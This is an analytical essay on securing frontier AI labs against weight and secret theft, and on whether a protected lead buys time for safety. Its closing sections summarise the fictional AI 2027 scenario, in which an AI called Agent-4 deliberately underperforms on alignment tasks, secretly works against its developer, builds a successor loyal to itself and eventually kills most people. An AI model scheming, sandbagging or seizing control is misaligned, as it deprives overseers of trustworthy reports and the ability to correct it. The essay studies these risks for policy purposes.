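# Securing AI labs: time for careful development, or fuel for the race

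## What labs protect, and what a lead is

Frontier AI developers, often called labs, are the companies that build the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A competitor or a foreign government might want to steal a lab's finished model or its knowledge of how to build the next one. Protecting these costs money and slows research, so people who study AI risk have argued about what the world gains from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a responsible lab that loses its secrets also loses its lead, and therefore the time to be careful. One objection is that a lab may use a protected lead to go even faster.

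### Weights and secrets

A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Training sets those numbers, so the file holds most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids that cost. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, which it may be possible to work out from the file. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

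Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove the developer's restraints. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the non-profit Palisade Research, described how his group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone could download.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. They range from a single sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, illustrates the value of such secrets with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. With the necessary chips, data and engineers, a rival that had learned the technique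 before its publication could have improved every model it trained from then on, though the technique alone would not have given it a model to run.

Labs can lose both assets to hackers and to their own staff. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) recalled an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. Secrets also leave when a researcher takes a job elsewhere and remembers what she worked on. A rival can use distillation, which means asking a model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This copies part of the model's ability without access to its file. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

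Security works best for model weights. The files run to terabytes, a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers, and even researchers rarely need to handle them directly. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that a lab can therefore limit what leaves the data centre so tightly that stealing a model costs more than recreating it. He is much less hopeful about secrets, which people can remember and pass on in a sentence or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalizing information so that few employees know a whole recipe. But the experts they consulted considered leaks through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

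Distillation is hard to prevent for a different reason. It trains one model on another's answers, and those answers are what the lab sells. Brundage doubts that a lab can block distillation without making its model less useful, though he also doubts that a distilled copy always matches the original. Security measures also can't stop a competitor from having the same idea six months later, so a lab could control its weights perfectly and still lose some of its lead.

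### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of protection for model weights, and most of the debate now uses it. The report defines each level by the attack it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who strike at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
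| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support |

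RAND is less confident about its highest security level, SL5, than about SL4. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The difference matters for any argument about rival governments, because RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-sized operations a year. SL4 therefore suits a lab that is one target among many, but a lab whose models could do most AI research would probably be a high-priority target for at least one of those powers.

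The measures also get more intrusive. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3 staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Protecting algorithmic secrets at the highest level could require networks with no outside connection, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a lab's budget, and he cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research might take five years. A first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now exists, but meeting it would take a lab much more work.

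The scale's budgets are out of date because they come from 2024, before AI could do much of an attacker's work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If an attack that needed ten professionals now needs two and a model, a lab has to improve its defences just to stay at the same level.

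### Where the labs stand

Labs do not announce their security level, so outsiders guess. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that labs were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, thought in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

Labs' security plans are easier to check than their practice. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site AI Lab Watch, compared three labs' published safety policies with RAND's scale and found that they planned only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI, which he called very inadequate. OpenAI's "High" standard sounded to him like SL2 or slightly better, and the company had not yet written its stricter "Critical" standard. Google DeepMind recommended, but did not commit to, roughly SL4 for the point at which humans are basically out of the research loop. Anthropic described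 its current standard, ASL-3, as protection against most attackers, excluding state programmes that target the company specifically and a class of insiders that Stein-Perlman thought suspiciously broad. Anthropic said its next standard would stop theft by states.

Anthropic no longer makes that promise on its own behalf. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one column for what the company plans to do and another for what the industry as a whole ought to do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", for models that can automate AI research, is in the industry column, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to that column unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stopped to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Stein-Perlman had asked labs to state what security they would think right if they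 had no competitors. The industry column comes close to answering this, although he expected them to say SL5.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as revised on 19 October, sets July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of the company's internal systems. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic writes that it still cannot "assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It also considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, a few months before the hardening is due.

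GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, a threshold for which the company had no security standard in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development. In August 2026 the company was tightening its infrastructure controls and preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

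A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that labs are at SL3, with parts of SL4 in place at the best ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims it could stop a major state that made stealing its weights a priority.

### How long the lead is

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe this directly because it lies in the future, so analysts approximate it by measuring how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's current best. The two times are equal as long as both sides keep progressing at the same speed.

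Most estimates of a lead compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. For cybersecurity alone, it put the gap at six to seven months in October.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. The gap has also changed over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by yaroslavvb, shows it peaking at almost ten months around December 2024 and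 shrinking to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

The same tracker gives a rough estimate of how far China is behind the United States in models that the public can use. The best open-weight model that yaroslavvb listed, GLM-5.2, is Chinese, and it matched GPT-5.4, a closed American model released 3.4 months earlier. This estimate leaves out models that labs keep in-house. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model that it had no plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Chinese labs may be holding models back as well, but if American labs are holding back more, the real lead is longer than the estimate.

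### Months and computing power

A lead in computing power differs from a lead in months, and a lab can lose one and keep the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the growth rates needed to convert between them. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these make "effective" computing power grow about fifteenfold a year, or roughly double every three months.

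So a follower with equally good methods and half the leader's training hardware would be about three months behind. If export controls froze the follower's stock of chips, it would have to make up the factor of two through better algorithms alone. At a threefold improvement a year, closing the same capability gap would take more than seven months, over twice as long.

A rival that steals the newest weights immediately erases the leader's lead in capability, measured in months, but not its lead in hardware. The leader keeps its data centres, so it can run more copies of the same model and train the next one sooner. A leader that stops training for three months ends up in a similar position, level with its rival on capability and still ahead on hardware.

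It is uncertain how quickly a lab with more hardware can regain a lead of months. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, found it surprising that the top closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more computing power their developers have. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar test scores, so part of the advantage may not show up in the tests.

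Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to produce better AI systems, would let a lab make more progress each month. One of Anthropic's thresholds for it is a doubling of the rate of progress. At that rate, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as six months did before, and a follower without such systems would need more than three months to make the same progress.

### What a lead can buy

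A leading lab can use the months of its lead for safety work, moving researchers and computing power from the next model to testing and correcting the present one. It can also pause, which means it stops developing more capable models altogether. If it wants to stay first, the pause can last no longer than the lead. eWeek reported that OpenAI paused one part of its work in August 2026, halting its largest planned reinforcement learning run so that it could strengthen its safeguards.

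A leading lab can also use its best model for AI research to try to get further ahead, or it can offer to slow down or share what it has if its rivals accept limits too. Safety work and pauses use up months of its lead, while faster development adds months if it succeeds, so a lab that means to be careful later always has a reason to speed up first.

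## The 2024 case for locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner set out his case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024, as Fortune (2025) recounts. He had spent the previous year at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems under human control, even those much smarter than people. He expected labs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, by around 2027. Copies of it could then do AI research, and in less than a year they might produce superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability. He calls this jump an intelligence explosion. He wants American labs to have a long lead when it begins, and he thought they were about to lose that lead because of their poor security.

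### Four premises

Aschenbrenner never lists his premises, but the safety part of his case needs four:

1. Without far better security, rivals will steal the leading labs' weights or secrets, and the lead will disappear.
2. Developers who are level with each other will cut safety work.
3. A lead gives its holder a margin of time for safety.
4. The leader will use that margin.

*Situational Awareness* argues hardest for its claim about theft. Its security chapter concedes that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much. The chapter's main concern is the theft of a model that can automate AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. China could immediately run copies of that model and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind the day before.

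Aschenbrenner considered algorithmic secrets more urgent, because labs were already developing the methods that AGI would need. At the rate algorithms were improving, American labs that kept their methods secret could soon have an advantage equivalent to ten to a hundred times more computing power. But thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He thought labs could fix this, because perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

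Aschenbrenner takes his historical example from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for a nuclear chain reaction, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe then got the same measurement wrong and had no published figure to check it against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the project.

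Aschenbrenner also forecast that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and by then open models had come much closer to closed ones. Leaks would explain this, but so would distillation, or Chinese researchers having the same ideas on their own, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast was right.

He bases the claim that evenly matched developers cut safety work on reasoning about motives. If a few months' lead could decide a military contest, China might skip precautions to get it, and the United States would have to race too. The labs' policies give the claim some support. All the policies Stein-Perlman reviewed for AI Lab Watch in 2025 left room for a company to abandon its plans. OpenAI, for instance, could lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI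 stayed more protective than the rival.

Chris Painter is policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped to devise these policies. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the original idea of such an "escape clause", which was that a company using it was supposed to warn the authorities and push for government intervention. So the companies expect that a careless rival could lead them to weaken their own safeguards. We can't infer from their escape clauses what a company with a long lead would do.

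Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right". With a lead of one or two years, the leader could take an extra six months for alignment research during the intelligence explosion, direct its AI to build defences against new weapons, or give human decision-makers time to think. He expects the extra months to be productive because, as he argues in the chapter *Superalignment*, a lot of easy research remains undone, and once people can trust AI systems slightly smarter than themselves, those systems can do alignment research too.

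He gives six months only as an example and does not show that it would be enough. The measured gap in 2026, about three months, is also much closer to the lead he considers useless than to the one he wants.

He writes that a healthy lead gives "room to maneuver" and the ability to "cash in" part of it, but he doesn't argue that the leader will do so. He is scathing about the labs' record, writing that "no lab has demonstrated much of a willingness to make any costly tradeoffs" for safety. In the chapter *The Project*, he adds that competition could push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion, and that Western labs would need to coordinate to give up some of their lead. A lab two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American lab, and keeping out Chinese spies doesn't widen that second gap.

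Aschenbrenner's solution is a national project, in which the leading labs merge under the direction of the US government. He expected one by 2027 or 2028. A merger would end the race between American labs, but someone in the project would still have to choose caution. He is not confident that a government would handle such decisions competently, but he thinks start-ups would be worse.

### Leading in order to win

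Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for its own sake. "The United States must win", he writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological advantage that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. He calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could secretly start a crash programme and gain a decisive advantage. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

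Whether safety and victory conflict depends on the length of the lead. A six-month delay would leave a country that is two years ahead with an eighteen-month lead, which Aschenbrenner considers an overwhelming military advantage, but it would erase a six-month lead entirely. He predicts that the United States would almost certainly race if it were only two months ahead, but he doesn't say what it should do with a six-month lead.

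The timing makes the choice harder. He would want the delay in the middle of the explosion, when nobody yet knows who will win, but the deal that would make waiting safe comes only after victory is certain. *The Project* describes a hypothetical case in which safety measurements look ambiguous, someone asks whether to delay the next training run by three months, and then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. Better security would prevent the theft, but delaying would still mean giving up three months in a contest that the people in charge believed months could decide.

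The critique *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and blames the essay for encouraging the race it predicts. It objects to "national securitisation", which means presenting a danger as a threat to the nation and so justifying extraordinary measures to defend it. Aschenbrenner answers that he is describing what governments will do once they understand the technology, whether anyone likes it or not.

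He may be right about governments, but the critique still points to a problem for his safety argument. Officials who pay for security because they see superintelligence as a decisive weapon will probably be reluctant to pause its development for six months.

### The argument before Aschenbrenner

A version of the safety argument that doesn't depend on competition between nations dates back to at least 2022. That year, Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim of GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, published the post *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They expected state hackers to target labs as AGI came closer. They argued that good security would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by easing the competitive pressure on labs and making it harder for incautious or uncooperative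 groups to build AGI.

They did not say how long a lead should be or which country should have it. Their argument depends on the owner of the stolen work being more careful than the thief, which is more plausible than the owner giving up months of progress for safety.

One commenter on the post pointed out that spying can also make a race safer. A developer may be less tempted to cut corners if its government's spies report that competitors are still far behind. Spying could also provide an imperfect check on whether rivals are keeping an agreement. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm.

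The point about spying is a problem for a policy of total secrecy. A lab that is two years ahead, but believes it is two months ahead, has no reason to slow down. If every lab hides its progress perfectly, each has to guess where the others are, and a frightened lab will probably guess that its rivals are close. Labs could reduce the problem by publishing how capable their models are while guarding the weights and methods, provided rivals believed them. But accurate information reassures the leading lab only when its lead is long, and news that a competitor is weeks behind would alarm it.

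Other readers of Ladish and Heim doubted that security was worthwhile. One thought it would slow careful developers while less careful ones carried on. Another replied that very little of the research that advances AI spreads by espionage anyway. That objection was stronger in 2022, when labs still published much of their work. By 2024, Aschenbrenner could answer that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, so a thief had much more to gain.

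### Why a lab can't secure itself alone

Stein-Perlman's argument is narrower than Aschenbrenner's and easier to defend. He considers AI that makes a lab's employees ten times faster, which he thinks would only roughly triple the overall rate of progress, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. He wrote for AI Lab Watch that if a rival can steal such an AI immediately, its developer "can't prioritize safety much without getting outraced". A lab that puts half of its computing power into safety research would fall behind a thief that has the same model and the same amount of computing power but puts none into safety.

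A lab has some margin if it has more computing power than the thief, but Aschenbrenner did not want to rely on that advantage. China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought it might build bigger data centres too.

Stein-Perlman thinks that protecting such an AI requires SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, and that preparing SL5 would take at least a couple of years. He therefore wants labs to work towards having the option to switch it on quickly. In May 2025 Thiergart said that labs were not on track to have even that option. Her task force has since aimed to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could activate it within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will by default probably arrive after AI has begun to automate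 AI research. Labs would then have their most valuable models before they could protect them from the strongest attackers.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* shows why a lab would lose speed. Besides isolating the network, a lab would have to test and cryptographically sign any code before running it next to the weights. Each protected cluster would sit in a single building with a deliberately slow outgoing connection, and staff would carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted drives. Labs that spread a training run over several sites might have to stop doing so. The standard also calls for security features that AI chips lack and that chipmakers need years to add.

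A lab that accepted all this alone would fall behind its competitors, so Stein-Perlman concludes that strong security requires coordination. The burden is heaviest for small labs. Someone told Painter that a company of about 30 people might have to halt its research and move the whole team onto security. Agreements between labs are also hard to police, because a lab can't easily prove how secure it is, and its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners.

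Governments could make the coordination easier. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially, although several of the writers work for a firm that sells AI security services. Aschenbrenner likewise called lab security a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would gain from shared restraint but nobody gains from restraint alone. He argued that if every American lab slowed by 10%, none would lose ground to the others, and the country would be better off with 90% of its speed than with a lead that China could steal.

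But even a shared slowdown uses up some of the lead over China. With a 10% slowdown, American labs would lose 2.4 months of progress in two years. If they had started three months ahead of a Chinese competitor that kept its full speed, they would end about two and a half weeks ahead. That is better than losing the whole lead to theft, but Aschenbrenner thought that even a lead of one or two months left no room for safety. The 10% is his illustration, and nobody knows how much SL5 would slow the labs. AI may take over some of the security work, as Stein-Perlman expects.

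### The premise that a lead is spent on caution

If the labs manage to coordinate and no rival can steal the leader's models, the leader has time to pause. But Aschenbrenner's remarks about decisive military advantage are a reason to train a stronger model instead.

Stein-Perlman needs to show only that a lab open to theft has little room for caution. Anyone who recommends security because it gives labs time for safety also has to show that the leading lab will use a protected lead to be careful. It might do so because the people in charge already want to be careful and only the fear of being overtaken stops them, or because the danger will become obvious to whoever gets there first. Aschenbrenner's low opinion of the labs counts against the first reason, and the second is a guess about how people will behave when they are ahead.

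## Two scenarios of a stolen model

Two scenarios give numbers for what the leader in AI loses when a rival steals its best model. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, wrote a short one in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The other is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a book-length forecast written as a story. In both, the theft puts the rival so close behind that the leader is afraid to slow down.

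### Levin's arithmetic

Levin imagines two rivals, X and Y, which could be companies or countries. X has a model that can automate 90% of the tasks in AI research. At full speed, X needs about four months to train a significantly better model, and another four months with that model to train something close to superintelligence. Y has a fifth of X's computing power. Levin assumes speed is proportional to computing power, so Y would need 20 months for each step if it had the same model.

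On these central estimates, the theft does little harm. X finishes in eight months and Y in 40, so X could work at a quarter of its full speed and still win comfortably. Levin's argument depends on how uncertain both sides are. X thinks there is an 80% chance that each of its own steps will take between two and eight months. Each side knows less about its rival than about itself, so its 80% ranges for the rival's steps are wider. Y's range for each of X's steps is one to 16 months, and X's range for each of Y's is five to 80.

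Levin then writes that X expects Y to reach superintelligence in five to 80 months, and that Y expects X to get there in one to 16. But those ranges each cover only one of the two steps. If both steps are fast or both are slow, X should expect Y to need 10 to 160 months in total, while X itself needs four to 16. Even with this correction, X can't rule out losing, because it might need 16 months and Y might need only 10.

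Without the weights, Y would first have to build a model as good as X's. Levin estimates that this would take about 18 months, with a range of 12 to 24 months for the whole job. He adds the low end, 12 months, to the five months from before, which gives X 17 months instead of five. Counting both of Y's remaining steps gives 22 months instead of 10.

| When Y reaches superintelligence | With X's weights | Without them |
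|---|---|---|
| Early end, as Levin counts it | 5 months | 12 + 5 = 17 months |
| Early end, counting both steps | 10 months | 12 + 10 = 22 months |
| Central estimate, counting both steps | 40 months | 18 + 40 = 58 months |

At the early end, X loses 12 months to the theft on either count. Suppose X expects to need eight months at full speed and wants to finish before Y possibly could. With the 10 months left after the theft, it can give a fifth of its computing power to safety work. Without the theft, it would have 22 months and could give almost two thirds. Levin says X could give more than half. His own figure of 17 months only just allows this, because X would need 16 months at half power.

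The example probably exaggerates the danger by treating X's speed and Y's speed as separate unknowns, when both depend on how hard the next two models are to build. If Y can complete a step in five months with a fifth of X's computing power, X ought to complete it in one month. If Y has the same model and no better methods, it would then lose to X at any level of difficulty, unless X slowed down a lot. This may not reassure X's decision-makers, since they can't rule out that Y has better methods.

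Levin supposes that X and Y will be frightened. If they are countries, each worries that the other's superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence and lead to a takeover. Their leaders think losing would be better than extinction, though perhaps not by much, and winning would be far better than losing. Neither can verify the other's promise to spend half its computing power on safety. Companies would feel the same pressure less intensely.

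The extra year matters to Levin partly because X and Y could use it to negotiate how to verify promises and share the benefits. He thinks X would come under enormous pressure to do this if the public learned of its progress almost as it happened. He is much more worried about an X that works in secret and simply tries to grab power. Outside pressure would give a protected leader a motive for caution that is missing from Aschenbrenner's essay, but only if people know about the project.

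### Habryka's objection: a rival you cannot see

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that stopping theft would calm a race. A country that fears its competitor has a decisive model, and can't steal the model to find out, may assume the worst and speed up. He guessed that the most stable arrangement was for the major nations to have access to each other's models.

Habryka compared this with counting nuclear warheads. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being well behind would be a disaster, each will invest more to guard against it. Each then sees the other investing more and responds by investing still more. They could end up in a race that neither wanted, even though their average guesses about each other were right. If they could count each other's warheads, they could stop. Habryka also thought there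 was less reason to sprint for a lead that rivals can steal, but he considered this a smaller benefit than being able to check where rivals stand. He wasn't confident about any of it, and said he didn't know whether better security would make the race better or worse.

His mechanism works only if rivals worry about being behind. One reply was that companies will probably underestimate how close their competitors are to superintelligence, as they underestimate how close they are themselves, so secrecy would keep them calm. Habryka agreed that countries were probably underestimating AI at the time, but he thought they might overreact later, as they did with COVID after a slow start.

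Another participant suggested keeping the weights secure but giving rivals limited access to the model, so they could question it and see how capable it was. Habryka replied that a rival would struggle to know whether it was talking to the best model or a deliberately weakened one. He thought inspection would bring much of the same benefit as theft if someone could solve that problem. Others expected that a serious effort could produce good enough checks, or that ordinary spying would provide them anyway.

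The comparison with warheads also fails when a country inspects another's model by stealing it, because the country then has the model, whereas counting warheads doesn't give the inspector any. A model that automates research speeds up work on the next one, while warheads are little help in building more warheads. A country with several thousand warheads can stop building them because it gains almost nothing from more, but a country that stole a powerful model and didn't use it to advance might give its opponent a huge advantage.

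Habryka accepted that spreading models that can automate research was dangerous for this reason. But he thought computing power would probably matter more than weights, which would make the contest more like the nuclear one. Levin's example fits this, since a thief with a fifth of the computing power takes five times as long.

Theft is also a poor way to reassure both sides, because only the thief sees the other's model. If Y steals X's model, Y learns how far ahead X was. X learns, at best, that Y has caught up, and still can't see what Y builds next. If X suspects a theft but can't confirm it, X is more uncertain than before. Habryka's stable arrangement would require each side to keep stealing from the other and neither to get much better at defence. He makes a good case for letting rivals see how capable a model is, but the case is much weaker for letting them take it.

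### Greenblatt's question: when security arrives

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, thought the discussion had framed the choice wrongly. He expects the US government to secure the labs eventually, so he cares about whether it acts before or after a theft.

Greenblatt described a scenario that goes badly. A lab builds a model, mainly for commercial reasons, that speeds up AI research perhaps tenfold. The risk of theft doesn't discourage the lab. Its security is weak, and China steals the model immediately. Shortly afterwards, the US government locks the lab down. China can't steal the next model, but it can use the stolen one to do research, so the United States races towards AI much smarter than humans to regain its lead. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position, and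 he thinks it would probably have delayed the most dangerous systems for longer.

This order of events combines Levin's worry with Habryka's. The rival has a model powerful enough to compete, and after the lockdown neither side can easily see what the other is training. Strict security also slows the leader just when it most wants speed.

Greenblatt is sceptical that unprepared labs would pause to install the security, especially if progress is fast. Even if they did, he thinks the pause might come too early to be most useful. He would rather a lab paused once it has AI that can transform research, and it needs good security before then to keep the lead that would let it pause.

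Habryka answered that the lockdown probably wouldn't work. Almost nothing built on modern computers is safe from a determined state, and he thought protecting model weights would be unprecedented, particularly if thousands of people had access or the servers were connected to the internet. In another LessWrong discussion, a supporter of strong security defined the goal as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. A commenter with experience of formal security work replied that no measures could achieve this for a file in active use. He thought the necessary isolation would basically shut a lab down, and that whoever skipped it would take the lead.

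If the sceptics are right, there may never be a protected lead to argue about, and labs would do better to plan for what happens after a theft. The timetable looks bad if Greenblatt is right, because the SL5 task force expects AI to start automating research before the strongest protection is ready.

### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* describes Greenblatt's order of events month by month. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent.

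In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese spies already take OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets regularly, but the weights are harder to steal because OpenBrain has reached SL3. The spies think they can steal the weights only once, because OpenBrain will then notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must therefore decide whether to take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance.

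AI 2027 describes a scenario in which OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027, tripling the speed of its algorithmic progress. The President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but China steals Agent-2 in February, before these can help. Using an insider's administrator access, the attackers break into about 25 servers and take 4% of the file from each, roughly 2.5 terabytes in total, in less than two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer and alerts the company, but too late to stop it.

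Military and intelligence staff then join OpenBrain's security team. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to an isolated site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. In episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that the theft intensifies the arms race by making it closer.

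The new security protects the weights, and China never steals another model. One last spy keeps passing on algorithmic secrets until August, when the government catches him by wiretapping employees. From then on, OpenBrain's lead is secure but short. DeepCent is two months behind and has about half as much computing power.

OpenBrain could stop for longer than those two months before losing first place, because DeepCent works at only half its pace and would need about four months to cover the ground that OpenBrain covered in two. The characters who argue against slowing down always cite the two-month figure.

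### One vote, two endings

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. The evidence against it is indirect. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when an older model adds random noise to them, as though Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Tools for reading its internal activity also pick up a suspicious amount of thinking about deception and AI takeover.

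The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor. Managers are interested, but they point out that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could give China the lead. After a whistleblower passes the team's memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives considers the same arguments. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

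Both endings have the same two-month lead and the same publicity that Levin hoped would make a leader behave. In the slowdown ending, two committee members change sides because of public pressure and their own fear of the AI. The lead is the best argument for the faction that wants to continue, but it doesn't decide the outcome.

In the race ending, OpenBrain spends almost none of its lead on safety. It makes some quick fixes that hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. By November the lead has grown to three months. China's leader, now afraid of American power and of AI itself, offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them, although the argument against a pause in October had been that the lead was too short to risk one. The AIs kill almost everyone in 2030.

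In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The company then trains a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December the two countries have AIs of similar ability, and OpenBrain has "burned their lead", as a footnote in *AI 2027* puts it.

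The President keeps OpenBrain competitive by taking over the AI projects of five other American companies and selling it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, which is five times DeepCent's share, the same ratio as in Levin's example. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China has to take against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% at first and later by 40%, and by February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again.

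There is no second slowdown. The President's AI adviser sets out three options, including a deal that would allow more caution, but the President chooses to try for outright victory. When superintelligence arrives in April, some people at OpenBrain beg for more time to check whether it is safe. Their leaders refuse because DeepCent is close behind. Humanity survives in this ending because the researchers' methods work, although nobody could be sure beforehand that they would.

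DeepCent never slows down. It suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but a pause would put it further behind. It instead adopts an alignment method that is supposed to have little effect on its speed, and the method fails. OpenBrain's caution and good security do not make DeepCent more careful.

### What the authors put in by hand

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is, because the authors choose each event. In *AI 2027*, they decided that the theft would succeed, that the gap afterwards would be two months, and how the committee would vote. They based these choices partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies. But anyone who cites *AI 2027* as evidence that theft causes racing is relying on the authors' judgement that it would.

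The successful slowdown rests on the most generous assumption, that a few months of work are enough to align the AI. Lifland and his co-authors chose it after they had written the race ending and wanted a more hopeful alternative. Lifland told AXRP that they had also tried to write a good ending for a world in which alignment takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic because the political assumptions it needed were too implausible.

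That failure is informative, but it came from a story in which China had already stolen Agent-2. Neither ending explores what would have happened if the theft had failed. DeepCent was six months behind in mid-2026, and AI 2027 says it was losing ground because its models were less help with research. Without Agent-2, it would presumably have been more than six months behind by the time of the vote. The safety team could then have asked for a three-month pause without risking OpenBrain's first place. The committee might still have refused, given how OpenBrain's leaders react in the race ending when their lead grows.

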